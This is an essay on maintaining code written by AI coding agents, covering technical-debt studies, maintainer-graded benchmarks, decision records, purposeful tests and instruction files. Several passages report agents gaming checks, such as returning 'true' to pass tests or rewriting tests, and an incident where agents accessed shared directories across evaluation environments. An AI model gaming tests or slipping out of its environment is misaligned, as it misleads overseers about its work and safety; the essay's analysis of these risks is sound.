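The same study found that Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's. Most of this roughly tenfold difference could come from the choice of measure alone. The study counted follow-up commits on only one file in each pull request, and Claude Code's typical pull request was more than nine times as long, so its count was divided by a much larger number of lines.

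### Complexity and warnings after teams adopt AI

The study by He and colleagues looks at whole projects. It covers 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first appearance of an instruction file, which an agent reads before it starts work. They then compared each project's progress with that of similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, which controls for trends that affected all projects, such as a general rise in GitHub activity.

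Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month after adoption, but the gain was gone after two months. SonarQube's warnings about possible faults rose by 30% and total cognitive complexity by about 42%, and both increases lasted. Duplication rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant.

Much of the increase comes from growth, because larger codebases contain more complexity and more warnings. When He and colleagues used a second model to account for codebase size and the pace of work, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than expected. So the projects mostly had more code to maintain, with problems at the usual rate and a modest amount of extra complexity.

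Technical debt alone does not explain why the early gain in speed didn't last. The study found that complexity slows later work, but estimated that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the benefit of Cursor, and it rose by only 42%. The researchers think many developers probably grew frustrated with the tool and used it less.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified more precisely which problems came from AI. They collected about 302,600 commits whose records name an AI tool as author or co-author, from 6,299 repositories. They then ran checking tools on the code just before and just after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 89.3% of the 484,366 problems were code smells.

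The same commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. But they introduced more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed, and the same was true of security weaknesses. An agent can remove an unused variable by looking at a few lines, whereas avoiding a security hole may require knowing where a piece of data came from.

Of the introduced problems, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. The share hardly depended on age, at 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that projects either clear up a problem fairly soon or leave it alone. The study also counts a problem as gone if someone deleted the file, so some of the cleanup was accidental.

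Liu and colleagues did not compare these figures with commits by people, because they could not be sure which commits were free of AI. The study therefore can't show that AI adds more debt than programmers do, and is more useful as a list of what to look for. The most common smell was code that catches every kind of error at once, often hiding the failure. This resembles the changed error handling that predicted trouble in CodeThread, and reviewers can check for it even if the complexity scores look fine.

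### Longer sequences and current models

Real systems go through many changes, and CodeThread covers only two. Pan, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, extended the idea to sequences of three changes, reconstructed from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. In all ten combinations of coding system and model, agents did worse on top of their own changes, by 5.6 points on average.

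Pan and colleagues found that most of the loss came from tests that the agent's earlier work had left failing, rather than from code that was hard to change. CodeThread discards first versions that fail the existing tests, which may be why it examines subtler causes. Pan and colleagues' finding is encouraging for teams, since failing tests are much easier to find than confusing code. But a team with few tests would miss the failures and pass them on to whoever made the next change.

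Passing tests is a low standard. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-generated pull requests (METR 2026). The maintainers would not have merged many changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Their possible reasons for rejecting a change included poor code quality and faults that the tests had missed.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, scores code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers write the grading criteria themselves. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

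Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. Its model solutions touch 67% more files than those in version 1.1. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored above 53% on the older version. Other models' scores fell much further. Gemini 4 Argon's, for example, dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%.

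A change earns partial credit for the criteria it meets, but nothing if it fails one that the maintainer considers essential, so these percentages are not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. The scores do show that the best models of late 2026 still often fall short of what maintainers want, even though they are far more capable than those in the repository studies. Cognition says models struggle to "respect unstated constraints, and anticipate long-term consequences of their changes". A maintainer can supply a missing constraint during review only if someone on the project still knows it.

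## Deciding which parts of a system people must understand

Nobody can keep up with all the code that agents now write. A developer on the blog threedots.tech describes a simple-looking, non-critical feature that came to 50,000 lines. In a side project it could have shipped unread, but in a production system the risk of an outage was too great. Reading it at an assumed 500 lines an hour would take 100 hours. Osmani adds that senior engineers could once review code faster than juniors could write it, and that AI has reversed this. Teams therefore have to choose which parts to understand, and some people think teams will soon need to understand very little of the code.

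### Whether an agent is like a compiler

Most programmers never read the machine code their compiler produces. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith expects manual review of AI-written code to die out in the same way, because "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". Manton Reece, who quotes this in *Read the code* (2026), replies that compilers are deterministic, so programmers can rely on their output.

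The need to guess what a vague request means probably separates agents from compilers more than determinism does. Even an agent that gave the same output every time would have to guess. The specification of a language such as C defines what each statement must do, so if a compiler gets one wrong, anyone can point to the rule it broke. If a shop's manager asks an agent to let customers cancel their orders, the request leaves open whether they can cancel after the parcel has gone out, and who then pays for delivery. A programmer working in C would have to settle both points before the compiler could do anything. The agent settles them itself, and unless someone asks, the answers exist only in the code.

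*Write-Only Code*, an essay by Joseph Ruscio on the website of the investor Heavybit, compares unread code to modern servers. Operators used to name each machine and look after it individually. Now they create identical servers automatically, and good teams replace any server that someone has logged in to by hand. But operators can discard a server because they have exact instructions for building the next one, and a prompt rarely specifies a program that exactly.

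Ruscio expects "a large and growing fraction of production code" to go unread, but still wants someone to answer for each system and keeps human reading as an expensive option for the most critical parts. Ruscio also proposes tracking "code reading coverage", the share of production code that a person has read, and lowering it as other safeguards improve. This section ends with an approach close to that, although a team could equally use the measure to notice that nobody has read its payment code.

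### Asking an agent to explain or rewrite the code

Someone who needs to know how a piece of code works can ask an agent, as most respondents in Jahan's survey already did. This makes it much easier to learn about code as needed, but the agent will mainly explain what it was asked about. A developer who asks how cancellation works may get an accurate account of refunds and never learn that cancelled orders still count toward a customer's loyalty discount. A good agent might mention this unprompted, but it couldn't tell whether the shop wanted it unless someone had recorded the intention.

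Which parts people must understand also depends on how well the agent understands the code. In October 2026, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested this in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* with 6,840 artificial programming tasks, such as deleting unused functions or passing a new value down a chain of functions. They made the tasks harder by adding more functions, steps or instructions. Language models without tools did worse as the tasks got harder. Six agents with tools stayed close to perfect on most tasks because they could search the code and write short scripts. Their scores slipped only on tasks with 200 separate instructions, except for Claude Opus 4.7's, which did not slip on those either.

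The researchers then built a task that was harder to script. Each program had two classes (bundles of related code) that did nearly the same calculations but wrote them differently. For example, one might contain "3 × a" where the other had "a + a + a". The agent had to move all the shared logic into one place and leave behind only the lines that differed. Accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200, but the agents kept the program's behavior intact in over 90% of cases. Most failures came from leaving too much code unmerged, which typically produced a working program with needless duplication. Agents improved most when matching lines used the same variable names, which suggests that they rely on names more than they should.

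The study's evidence from real projects is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public repositories, agents failed more often when they made more tool calls to read and analyze code. The correlation with success was −0.20, compared with −0.16 for the number of lines edited. These correlations account for only about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success, so neither measure predicts it well. The evidence for the "bottleneck" in the title therefore comes mostly from the merging task. The agents also ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken.

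More importantly for maintainers, the tasks could test whether an agent knew what code does, but not whether it knew why it was written that way. The artificial programs computed random formulas, so nobody had a reason for writing them as they did.

Another argument is that code is now so cheap that a team can have an agent rewrite it instead of understanding it. StrongDM, which makes security software, has moved far toward this approach. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company's agents built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, to test its products against. McCarthy, the company's technology chief, says such copies were always possible but not worth the money until now.

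Those copies had originals to imitate, but when a company rewrites its own order system, the old code may be the only complete record of what the system does, including odd behavior that other programs rely on. In the CodeThread experiment, even small differences in error handling predicted trouble with the next change. Rewriting is safest when someone can list the behavior that must stay the same.

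### Tests and proofs instead of reading

StrongDM's AI team also has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". At first it relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team moved to what it calls scenarios, which describe what a user wants to get done, and it often keeps them outside the codebase. A language model judges what fraction of the trial runs would satisfy the user.

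Keeping the scenarios away from the agent makes them harder to cheat, but they still cover only what someone thought to describe. If no scenario has a customer cancel an order paid for partly with a gift card, nothing checks where the money goes. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that got past the scenarios, so it's hard to say how well the approach works, even at StrongDM.

Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, likens a passing test to an experiment because it shows only that the code is right for the conditions it checks. A mathematical proof can cover every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software, after which "we wouldn't even need to bother looking at the AI-generated code any more".

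Proofs used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. An AI can do this work without anyone having to trust it, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty then moves to the specification, the exact statement of what the code must do. For example, if the specification requires only that the shop never refund more than a customer paid, a program that never refunds anybody would pass.

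The most convincing argument against reading code is that people can instead understand a shorter statement of the properties it must have. This works for properties that someone can state exactly, such as refund limits or who may open a file. It doesn't help much with judging whether a screen is confusing, and people still have to understand the business well enough to notice when a property is missing.

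### When people have to step in

*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand, and that understanding a system lets people repair it when the AI fails. The first claim is too strong, since a company can be liable for a fault whether or not anyone there understood it. The second is more convincing. If an agent can't fix an outage, perhaps because the fault lies in a supplier's system that it can't inspect, people have to take over, and a team that has never studied the code must start reading it while customers wait.

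A company can also lose access to the model through an outage at the provider, a price rise or the end of a contract. For most teams, the cheapest protection is a second provider. A second provider helps less in an emergency where the company's own network is down and no outside model can reach the system. People also need to have kept the skill to debug the system without a model, since knowing how it works is not enough.

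AI developers have a further reason to understand the code that tests and monitors their models. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, probably including some that tests or monitors Claude. An agent that writes "return true" in a shop's test can let a broken feature through. The same shortcut in a safety test could make a model look safer than it is, and no outage would alert the people relying on the result.

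Hidden problems of this kind occur in research on agents. After Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel ran their experiments, OpenAI disclosed that agents had communicated across environments in an incident. They checked their records and found that agents had opened shared directories in 11% of runs and looked up other agents' sessions in under 0.2%. They repeated runs in sealed environments and got the same accuracy, so the leak did little harm. They had to know how their test setup worked to recognize that the disclosure might apply to it.

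### What the law requires companies to document

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that regulation is not ready for code that no person reviews. Some laws and standards do already require companies to be able to describe their software. The broadest recent one is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to:

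- assess the product's security risks, and keep the assessment up to date for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years;
- describe the design, including, where applicable, how the software's components build on each other and fit together;
- keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the product goes on sale, or for the support period if that is longer;
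- report a weakness that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it, and give further details within 72 hours.

Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, and the other main duties apply from December 11, 2027 (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, 2026). The reporting duty already covers older products, but products on the market before the December 2027 date must meet the other duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after it. A company whose agents keep reworking an old product should check whether the changes amount to a substantial modification.

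None of these duties requires a person to have read the code. An agent could write the whole description, and an inspector might accept the file even if nobody at the company had studied it. The reporting deadlines are harder to meet that way. After a severe security incident, the manufacturer must also submit a final report, normally within a month of its 72-hour notification, that includes the likely threat or root cause. A team that can't judge its agent's diagnosis wouldn't know whether the cause it reported was right.

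Aviation and medical standards require more detail, and the requirements increase with the danger. DO-178C (2011), the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels based on how a failure could affect the flight. At the top three, developers must be able to trace requirements through the design to the code and back. At the lowest, where a failure has no effect on safety, the standard sets no objectives. IEC 62304, a 2006 standard for medical device software, was amended in 2015. The amended version requires a documented architecture for software in its two more dangerous classes, and a detailed design of each unit only in the most dangerous one.

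### Estimating what understanding is worth

Most software falls outside those standards, so a team has to judge for itself where understanding is worth the cost. A rough calculation helps, though every figure in this one is an assumption. Suppose a part of a system has two serious incidents a year, and the agent fails to fix one incident in ten. When it fails, people who don't know the code take 20 hours longer to restore service than people who do. The expected extra downtime is:

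2 incidents × 10% × 20 hours = 4 hours a year

Suppose also that three people each spend ten hours a month keeping up with this part. At $100 an hour, that costs $36,000 a year.

| Part of the system | Cost of an hour's downtime | Expected yearly loss without understanding | Cost of staying informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $50,000 | $200,000 | $36,000 |
| Internal sales report | $200 | $800 | $36,000 |

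Staying informed is easily worth it for payments and a waste of money for the sales report. The break-even point is $9,000 an hour.

The result for payments depends heavily on the agent's 10% failure rate. If the agent failed in only 1% of incidents, the expected loss would fall to $20,000, and keeping people informed would cost more than it saved. The decision changes at a failure rate of 1.8%, and few teams have enough incidents to tell 1% from 10%. The 20-hour figure could also be far too low. If one failure in ten took 200 extra hours, the average would rise to 38 hours and the expected loss to $380,000.

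The yearly average also hides how uneven the losses would be. With these numbers, each failure costs an extra $1 million and the agent fails about once in five years, but there is a 35% chance of going five years without a failure. After five such years, a manager could reasonably conclude that the $180,000 spent had brought no visible benefit, and cut the budget just before it was needed.

And the calculation counts only downtime, so it leaves out errors a program makes while it is running, such as underpaying staff without anyone noticing or showing customers each other's addresses.

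### Three levels of required understanding

Because the estimate is so uncertain, it works better for sorting parts of a system into broad levels than for setting an exact budget. The names and boundaries of the levels here are a proposal that no experiment has tested.

| Level | What people must be able to do | Examples in an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Say what the part is for, who relies on it and what data it can reach, and switch it off | Internal sales report, prototype of a new page |
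| Design | Also explain how its main pieces fit together, which rules must always hold and why, and judge whether an agent's diagnosis makes sense | Product search, stock levels |
| Code | Also follow the code itself, and find and repair faults without an agent | Payments, login, restoring backups |

At the purpose level, nobody needs to read the code. Ewerlöf names four kinds of software that don't strictly require people to read it: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results someone can check, and AI built to attack others, where damage is the aim. The first three belong at this level. At the design level, people read the specification, the main tests and the points where parts connect, and leave most of the remaining lines to the agent. At the code level, a person reads every change. At least two people should meet the requirement at the design and code levels, so that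 the knowledge isn't lost when one of them leaves.

To choose a level, a team can estimate the expected loss and check whether the decision would change if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five. If five times the loss is still below the cost of staying informed, the purpose level is enough. If a fifth of the loss is still above that cost, the part needs the code level. Anything in between gets the design level, which should cost less than the full $36,000. With the assumed figures, five times the loss for the sales report is $4,000, so the purpose level is enough. A fifth of the loss for payments is $40,000, so payments need the code level. Product search, at an assumed $5,000 an hour, has an expected loss of $20,000 and gets the design level. The factor of five is a judgment, and a team with good incident records could use a smaller one.

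People need to understand some parts at the level of code, whatever the result of the calculation. These include any part that could injure someone or expose private data, and the code that checks the agents' own work, because a fault there hides faults elsewhere. A proof that a part meets its specification can lower the requirement for that part if people understand the specification and it covers everything that matters.

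The team also has to know how far a fault could spread. Ruscio calls this the "Slop Radius", the reach of unintended behavior before someone detects or contains it. A sales report that only a manager reads has a small radius. If the purchasing department later starts ordering stock automatically from its figures, a wrong total could fill a warehouse with unneeded stock, so the report should move up a level even though its code hasn't changed.

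## Recording goals and decisions before they are lost

At the design and code levels, people must know which rules a system has to follow and why. They can usually find a rule in the code, but rarely the reason for it. The code seldom records the contract or outage that led to a choice, or the options that somebody turned down.

A program might wait 300 milliseconds after a user's last keystroke before responding. Osmani (2026) observes in *The Intent Debt* that this number could come from a design decision or a speed test, or someone could have typed it once and never reconsidered it. The code would look the same in each case, so an agent can offer a plausible explanation but has nothing to check it against.

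The person who chose the number could have explained it in a sentence that day. Storey advises teams to record their intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is hard and sometimes impossible. With agents, the reason may be missing from the start. Osmani imagines a team whose only explanation for its design is that "an agent suggested it and it seemed fine".

Teams can use five kinds of record, listed here in the order they come up during the work:

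| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it preserves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whoever wants the change, often with an agent's help | The agent, then reviewers | Goals and limits | The agent fills the gaps by guessing |
| Decision record | The people who decided, or an agent working from their notes | Anyone about to change that part | Reasons and rejected options | Nobody writes one for a small choice, or nobody looks it up |
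| Test that states a purpose | A developer or an agent | Anyone whose change makes it fail | One rule, in a form a machine can check | It covers only what somebody thought of, and an agent can rewrite it |
| Instruction file | Developers, or an agent's setup command | The agent, in every session | Commands and conventions | It goes out of date and agents still obey it |
| Saved session | A tool, automatically | People investigating a change, and later agents | Requests and the agent's steps | It is too long to read, and lacks any reason that nobody typed |

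### Specifications

A specification is written before the code and describes what a change should achieve. Osmani recommends that it cover the goals, the constraints and what counts as finished, and leave the implementation open. For a payment service, one requirement might be that customers don't lose an order because of a short fault at the bank.

The agent settles whatever the specification leaves open, as it did with the shop's cancelled orders. Osmani points out that writing a specification detailed enough to prevent this would amount to writing the program again in a slower language. Osmani advises recording the reasons for choices where a mistake would do serious harm. In an online shop, that includes the rules for charging cards but probably not the layout of the sales report.

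Sometimes people notice that a rule was never recorded only after an agent breaks it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that follow the request, match the surrounding code and pass the tests, yet break a business rule that nobody had put in the repository. If an expert spots the mistake but explains the rule only in conversation, the next agent can make the same mistake, so the correction is a good time to write the rule down.

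### A decision record for a payment service

Michael Nygard popularized short decision records in 2011. His template, described in *One Size Fits All?* (2026), has headings for status, context, decision and consequences. The record below, for an invented payment service, adds the rejected options and a note on when to reconsider.

```text
Decision 12: Retry a failed charge at most three times

Date: March 9, 2026
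Status: Accepted
Decided by: Maria Lopez (payments), Tom Becker (finance)

Context
On the night of March 3, the bank answered "try again" for 212 cards. Our code retried every five minutes for 12 hours and made about 30,000 failed charges. The bank charged us $0.10 for each, about $3,000 in total. The bank now allows five attempts per card per day and will suspend our account if we exceed that.

Decision
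When the bank answers "try again", we wait an hour and retry. After
three retries we stop and email the customer.

Two options were rejected. The first was not to retry at all, which was rejected because most charges that fail this way succeed within three hours. The second was to retry every hour for a day, which would break the bank's limit.

Consequences
We lose some orders when a fault lasts longer than three hours.
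Staff can restart those orders by hand the next day.

Reconsider if
We change banks, or the bank changes its limit.

Test: test_stops_after_three_retries
```

Someone who took part in the decision could write this record in a few minutes. Two years later, a newcomer could find the number three in the code but not the bank's warning. Listing the rejected options is worth the extra lines because people are likely to propose them again.

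An agent can write much of a decision record. Software architects in a focus group reported using AI to generate these records, but insisted that people should judge the reasons (*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, 2026). *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the developer should state the choice and its reason in one line, then use a stored command to have the agent turn that line into a formatted entry. If an agent writes the whole record from finished code, it has to guess the reason, and later readers can't tell that guess from the developer's actual reason.

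In *Lore*, Stetsenko (2026) doubts that decision records capture small choices. Teams write them for big questions, such as which database to use, but according to Stetsenko they leave out details such as retry logic. *Lore* proposes putting the reasons for each change in its commit message, with labelled lines for constraints, rejected options and warnings to future developers.

A commit message stays attached to the change it explains, so nobody can update one and forget the other. But the reason it gives can stop applying, for example when the shop changes banks, and developers will only find it if they think to search the history. Stetsenko proposes comparing two teams over six months, one with Lore and one without, but reports no results. A team could keep full records for the rules that would do the most damage if broken and use commit messages for the rest.

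### Tests that state a purpose

The code behind decision 12 might look like this:

```python
def charge(order, bank):
    answer = bank.charge(order)
    retries = 0
    while answer == "try again" and retries < 3:
        wait_one_hour()
        answer = bank.charge(order)
        retries += 1
    return answer
```

Suppose the service has three tests, which skip the waiting. In the first, the bank accepts the charge immediately. In the second, it answers "try again" twice and then accepts. The third uses an expired card, which the bank refuses outright, and checks that the code doesn't retry.

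A manager who has never seen the record asks an agent to stop losing orders during long bank faults. The agent deletes `and retries < 3`. All three tests still pass, because none of them uses a card that keeps failing. A reviewer sees a tiny change that does what the manager wanted. During the next long fault, the service tries each affected card about 25 times a day, and the bank suspends the account.

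The agent could not tell whether the limit protected something or was an arbitrary number. With the record, it could have told the manager about the bank's rule before changing anything. It would still have to find the record, so the developers should also put a comment beside the limit that points to decision 12.

Agents' own tests often have the same gap. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the tests check what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. In one task, the researchers replaced the body of an email-handling function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used a case where zero was the right answer.

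A test for the retry limit needs a bank that keeps failing:

```python
def test_stops_after_three_retries():
    # The bank suspends our account if we exceed its daily limit.
    # See decision 12 before changing this number.
    bank = FakeBank(["try again"] * 10 + ["paid"])
    charge(order, bank)
    assert bank.attempts == 4
```

The four attempts are the original charge and three retries. Without the limit, the function would make 11 attempts and the test would fail. The comment matters too, because without it an agent trying to get every test to pass might decide that this one is out of date and change the 4 to 11. The agent could still do so with the comment there, but a reviewer would then have a clear reason to reject the change.

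### What instruction files contain and whether they help

A team can also put the rule where the agent will see it in every session. Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*. About 26% had an instruction file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the typical project's instructions were 818 words long. Most of these projects gave a reason somewhere, but 74% of individual instructions had none, and only 10.8% of the projects mentioned an incident or other evidence. Language models classified the text, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is clear that most of these files record what to do much more often than why.

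In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had added such files. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file and with a file the agent had generated.

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised costs by 23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%. On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, generated files again made no clear difference to success and raised costs by 20%.

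The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned a package tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent can't find in the repository, such as an unusual convention.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs with somewhat newer models. Agents that nearly succeeded had usually made a design or coding mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented. But the study used 17 tasks, which gave it only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

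Both trials measured whether a change passed tests, so an instruction that stopped an agent from deleting the retry limit would not improve the results unless a test covered the limit. The trials are good evidence against a large improvement in ordinary coding, but they provide little evidence about rules that no test covers.

Evidence on code quality is more favorable but less direct. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Cognitive complexity rose by 53% in projects with no instruction files or other saved AI settings, and by 27% in projects that had them. The projects with files were also more popular and active, so more careful developers or better models may explain the smaller rise. The difference could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating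 the groups as independent, gives about an 18% chance of a difference this large if the files had no effect.

### The danger of obeying an old instruction

The same obedience causes trouble when an instruction is out of date. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for different conventions from those used in the existing code. In one, the file told agents to report messages with "print", while all the code used a logging system. When agents added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file.

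Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu think this happens because agents receive the file as an instruction and the code only as information.

They then added a sentence telling agents to follow the conventions in existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report every conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The instruction suits conventions such as logging, but it could cause problems for decision 12. If someone had deleted the retry limit by mistake, an agent following this instruction might not restore it. For rules with serious consequences, a team would do better to have the agent stop and ask.

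### Flaws in skill files

A skill file (SKILL.md) tells an agent how to do one kind of job, such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent loads it only when that job comes up. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) collected 26 recommendations for writing these files from 29 online sources, then checked 238 popular skills against them. Only one file followed all 26. The average file broke 10.5, and the people who wrote the files seldom fixed the problems later.

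This finding may be less serious than it sounds. Twenty of the 26 "skill smells" are omissions, such as having no decision tree, and a short skill may not need one. A language model did most of the checking and made a fair number of mistakes. Hong and colleagues also didn't test whether agents do worse with files that have more smells. Some of the omissions still look worth fixing. For example, 77% of the files gave the agent no way to ask a person for feedback, and an agent should ask before it removes a payment limit.

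### What helps an agent and what helps a person

A person can learn a project's practical facts once, but an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one and needs them again. In one of Khatri's projects, the instruction file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but it is plausible that the warning saved time by reducing full test runs.

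Overviews probably help people more than agents. An agent can search thousands of files in seconds, whereas a new employee needs to know roughly what the main parts are before they can ask a sensible question. People also remember stories. An engineer who has heard about the night of 30,000 failed charges is likely to be careful with retries elsewhere in the system, while an agent needs to be told how far the rule extends. None of these trials tested people, so the fact that agents do equally well without an overview isn't enough reason for a team to delete it.

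Reasons should help both, since a person or an agent who knows why a rule exists can judge whether it still applies.

### Saved sessions and records of who wrote the code

Some teams also keep the conversation in which the agent did the work. Entire, a tool for this, saves the prompts, transcript and tool calls, and adds an identifier to the commit message so that people can find them. It also records which changes came from the agent and which from a person. Anyone can read these sessions if the repository is public, and *SWE-chat* (2026) collected its data from such sessions. A team should therefore check that its sessions contain no passwords or customer details.

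If an agent had removed the retry limit, the saved session would show the manager's request and the agent's response. An investigator could soon see that nobody had mentioned the bank's rule, but the session wouldn't contain the rule itself.

*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* argues against treating long transcripts as the record, because much of a session is dead ends. A summary is easier to read but may leave out what matters. A project developing scientific software under nuclear quality rules found that AI-written summaries of its session logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions (*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development*, 2026). It makes sense to keep the full transcript as evidence for investigations and write a separate decision record for everyday use.

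Projects disagree about whether to label AI-written code. Among those with rules for commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% forbid crediting the AI and about half as many require it. But for pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. Forbidding labels makes it harder for a team to find AI-written code. Even with a label, the team can't assume that nobody understands the code, because somebody may have studied it carefully since the agent wrote it.

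### A product with all its documents in the repository

OpenAI has tried keeping everything an agent needs in one place. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote every line, including tests and documentation. After five months, the product had about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests, from a team that grew from three engineers to seven.

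The team first tried one big AGENTS.md. It left less room in the model's context window for the task and the code, and its rules quickly went out of date. The team then cut the file to a table of contents of about 100 lines, which points to a folder of product specifications, design documents and plans. The plans for complex work include a log of decisions. If engineers settle a design question in a chat, they have to record the answer in the repository, because Codex can't see the chat. Lopopolo notes that someone hired three months later wouldn't know about the decision either.

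This shows that a small team can run a large project this way for five months, but not that the engineers understood the product. The reported figures work out to roughly 670 lines per pull request and 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Each engineer would need nearly five hours a day to read it all at the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier, and the team didn't require people to review changes.

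The documents may not close that gap. The team organized the repository primarily for Codex, and Codex wrote the design history as well as the code. Codex could record an engineer's explanation for a choice, but the choices it made itself had no human reason to record. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

### Whether agents lead people to write more down

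Agents give developers a new motive to write documentation. Writing it takes time, and the benefit used to go mostly to somebody else months later. Now the author can benefit the same day, when the next agent session starts with that information.

A survey of Microsoft developers offers some evidence that this is happening. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 331 developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Some described writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, in the form of specifications, success criteria and notes for agents. One wrote that specifications were "increasingly using the Markdown file format so AI can read them". Choudhuri and colleagues argue that the next developer can also learn from documents written to teach the next agent.

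Few people mentioned this kind of work. About 16 (4.8%) described building things for agents, which included software as well as notes, and about nine (2.7%) described setting standards for AI's work. The question didn't ask about documentation, so more may have been writing it without saying so. On the other hand, only 8.9% of the invited developers answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

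The survey suggests that agents can prompt people to write down what they know. It didn't cover the documents themselves, so it can't show that they got better or that colleagues learned from them. A team could test its own documents by giving a new employee the payment service's records and asking why the code stops after three retries.

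## Keeping documentation accurate when agents write code and text

A new employee on the payment service will need comments, reference pages and operating instructions as well as decision 12. Decision 12 records what two people chose in March and will stay true even if the code changes. The others describe how the service works now, so a change to the code can make them false.

### How one change leaves five documents wrong

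Suppose the bank raises its limit from five attempts per card per day to ten, and the team decides to retry five times instead of three. An agent changes `retries < 3` to `retries < 5` and updates the test to expect six attempts. Every test passes, and the change is correct. But other text still describes the old limit:

| Text | What it tells readers | What happens after the change |
|---|---|---|
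| Comment above the function | The code gives up after three retries | It gives up after five |
| Reference page | A card gets at most four attempts | It gets up to six |
| Architecture overview | Every charge finishes within three hours, so the warehouse holds the goods for four | A charge can take five hours, and the warehouse may sell the goods to someone else first |
| Operating instructions | An order still pending after four hours is stuck, so take the payment by hand | The order may be waiting for its last retry, and the customer pays twice |
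| Onboarding guide | Run the practice failure and look for four attempts in the log | The newcomer finds six and thinks they have broken something |

The comment is only a few lines from the edit, so the agent may well fix it. The operating instructions are harder to catch. Whoever wrote them worked out that three retries take three hours, added an hour to be safe, and wrote down only "four hours", so a search for "three retries" won't find them.

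The outdated line in the overview also points to a real fault, because the warehouse program still releases goods after four hours. If that program has its own repository, the payment service's tests won't show the conflict.

Outdated text can lead to bugs. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes a study of four large codebases, which found that two outdated comments in Mozilla's code had caused bugs in later versions.

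### How often agents update the documents

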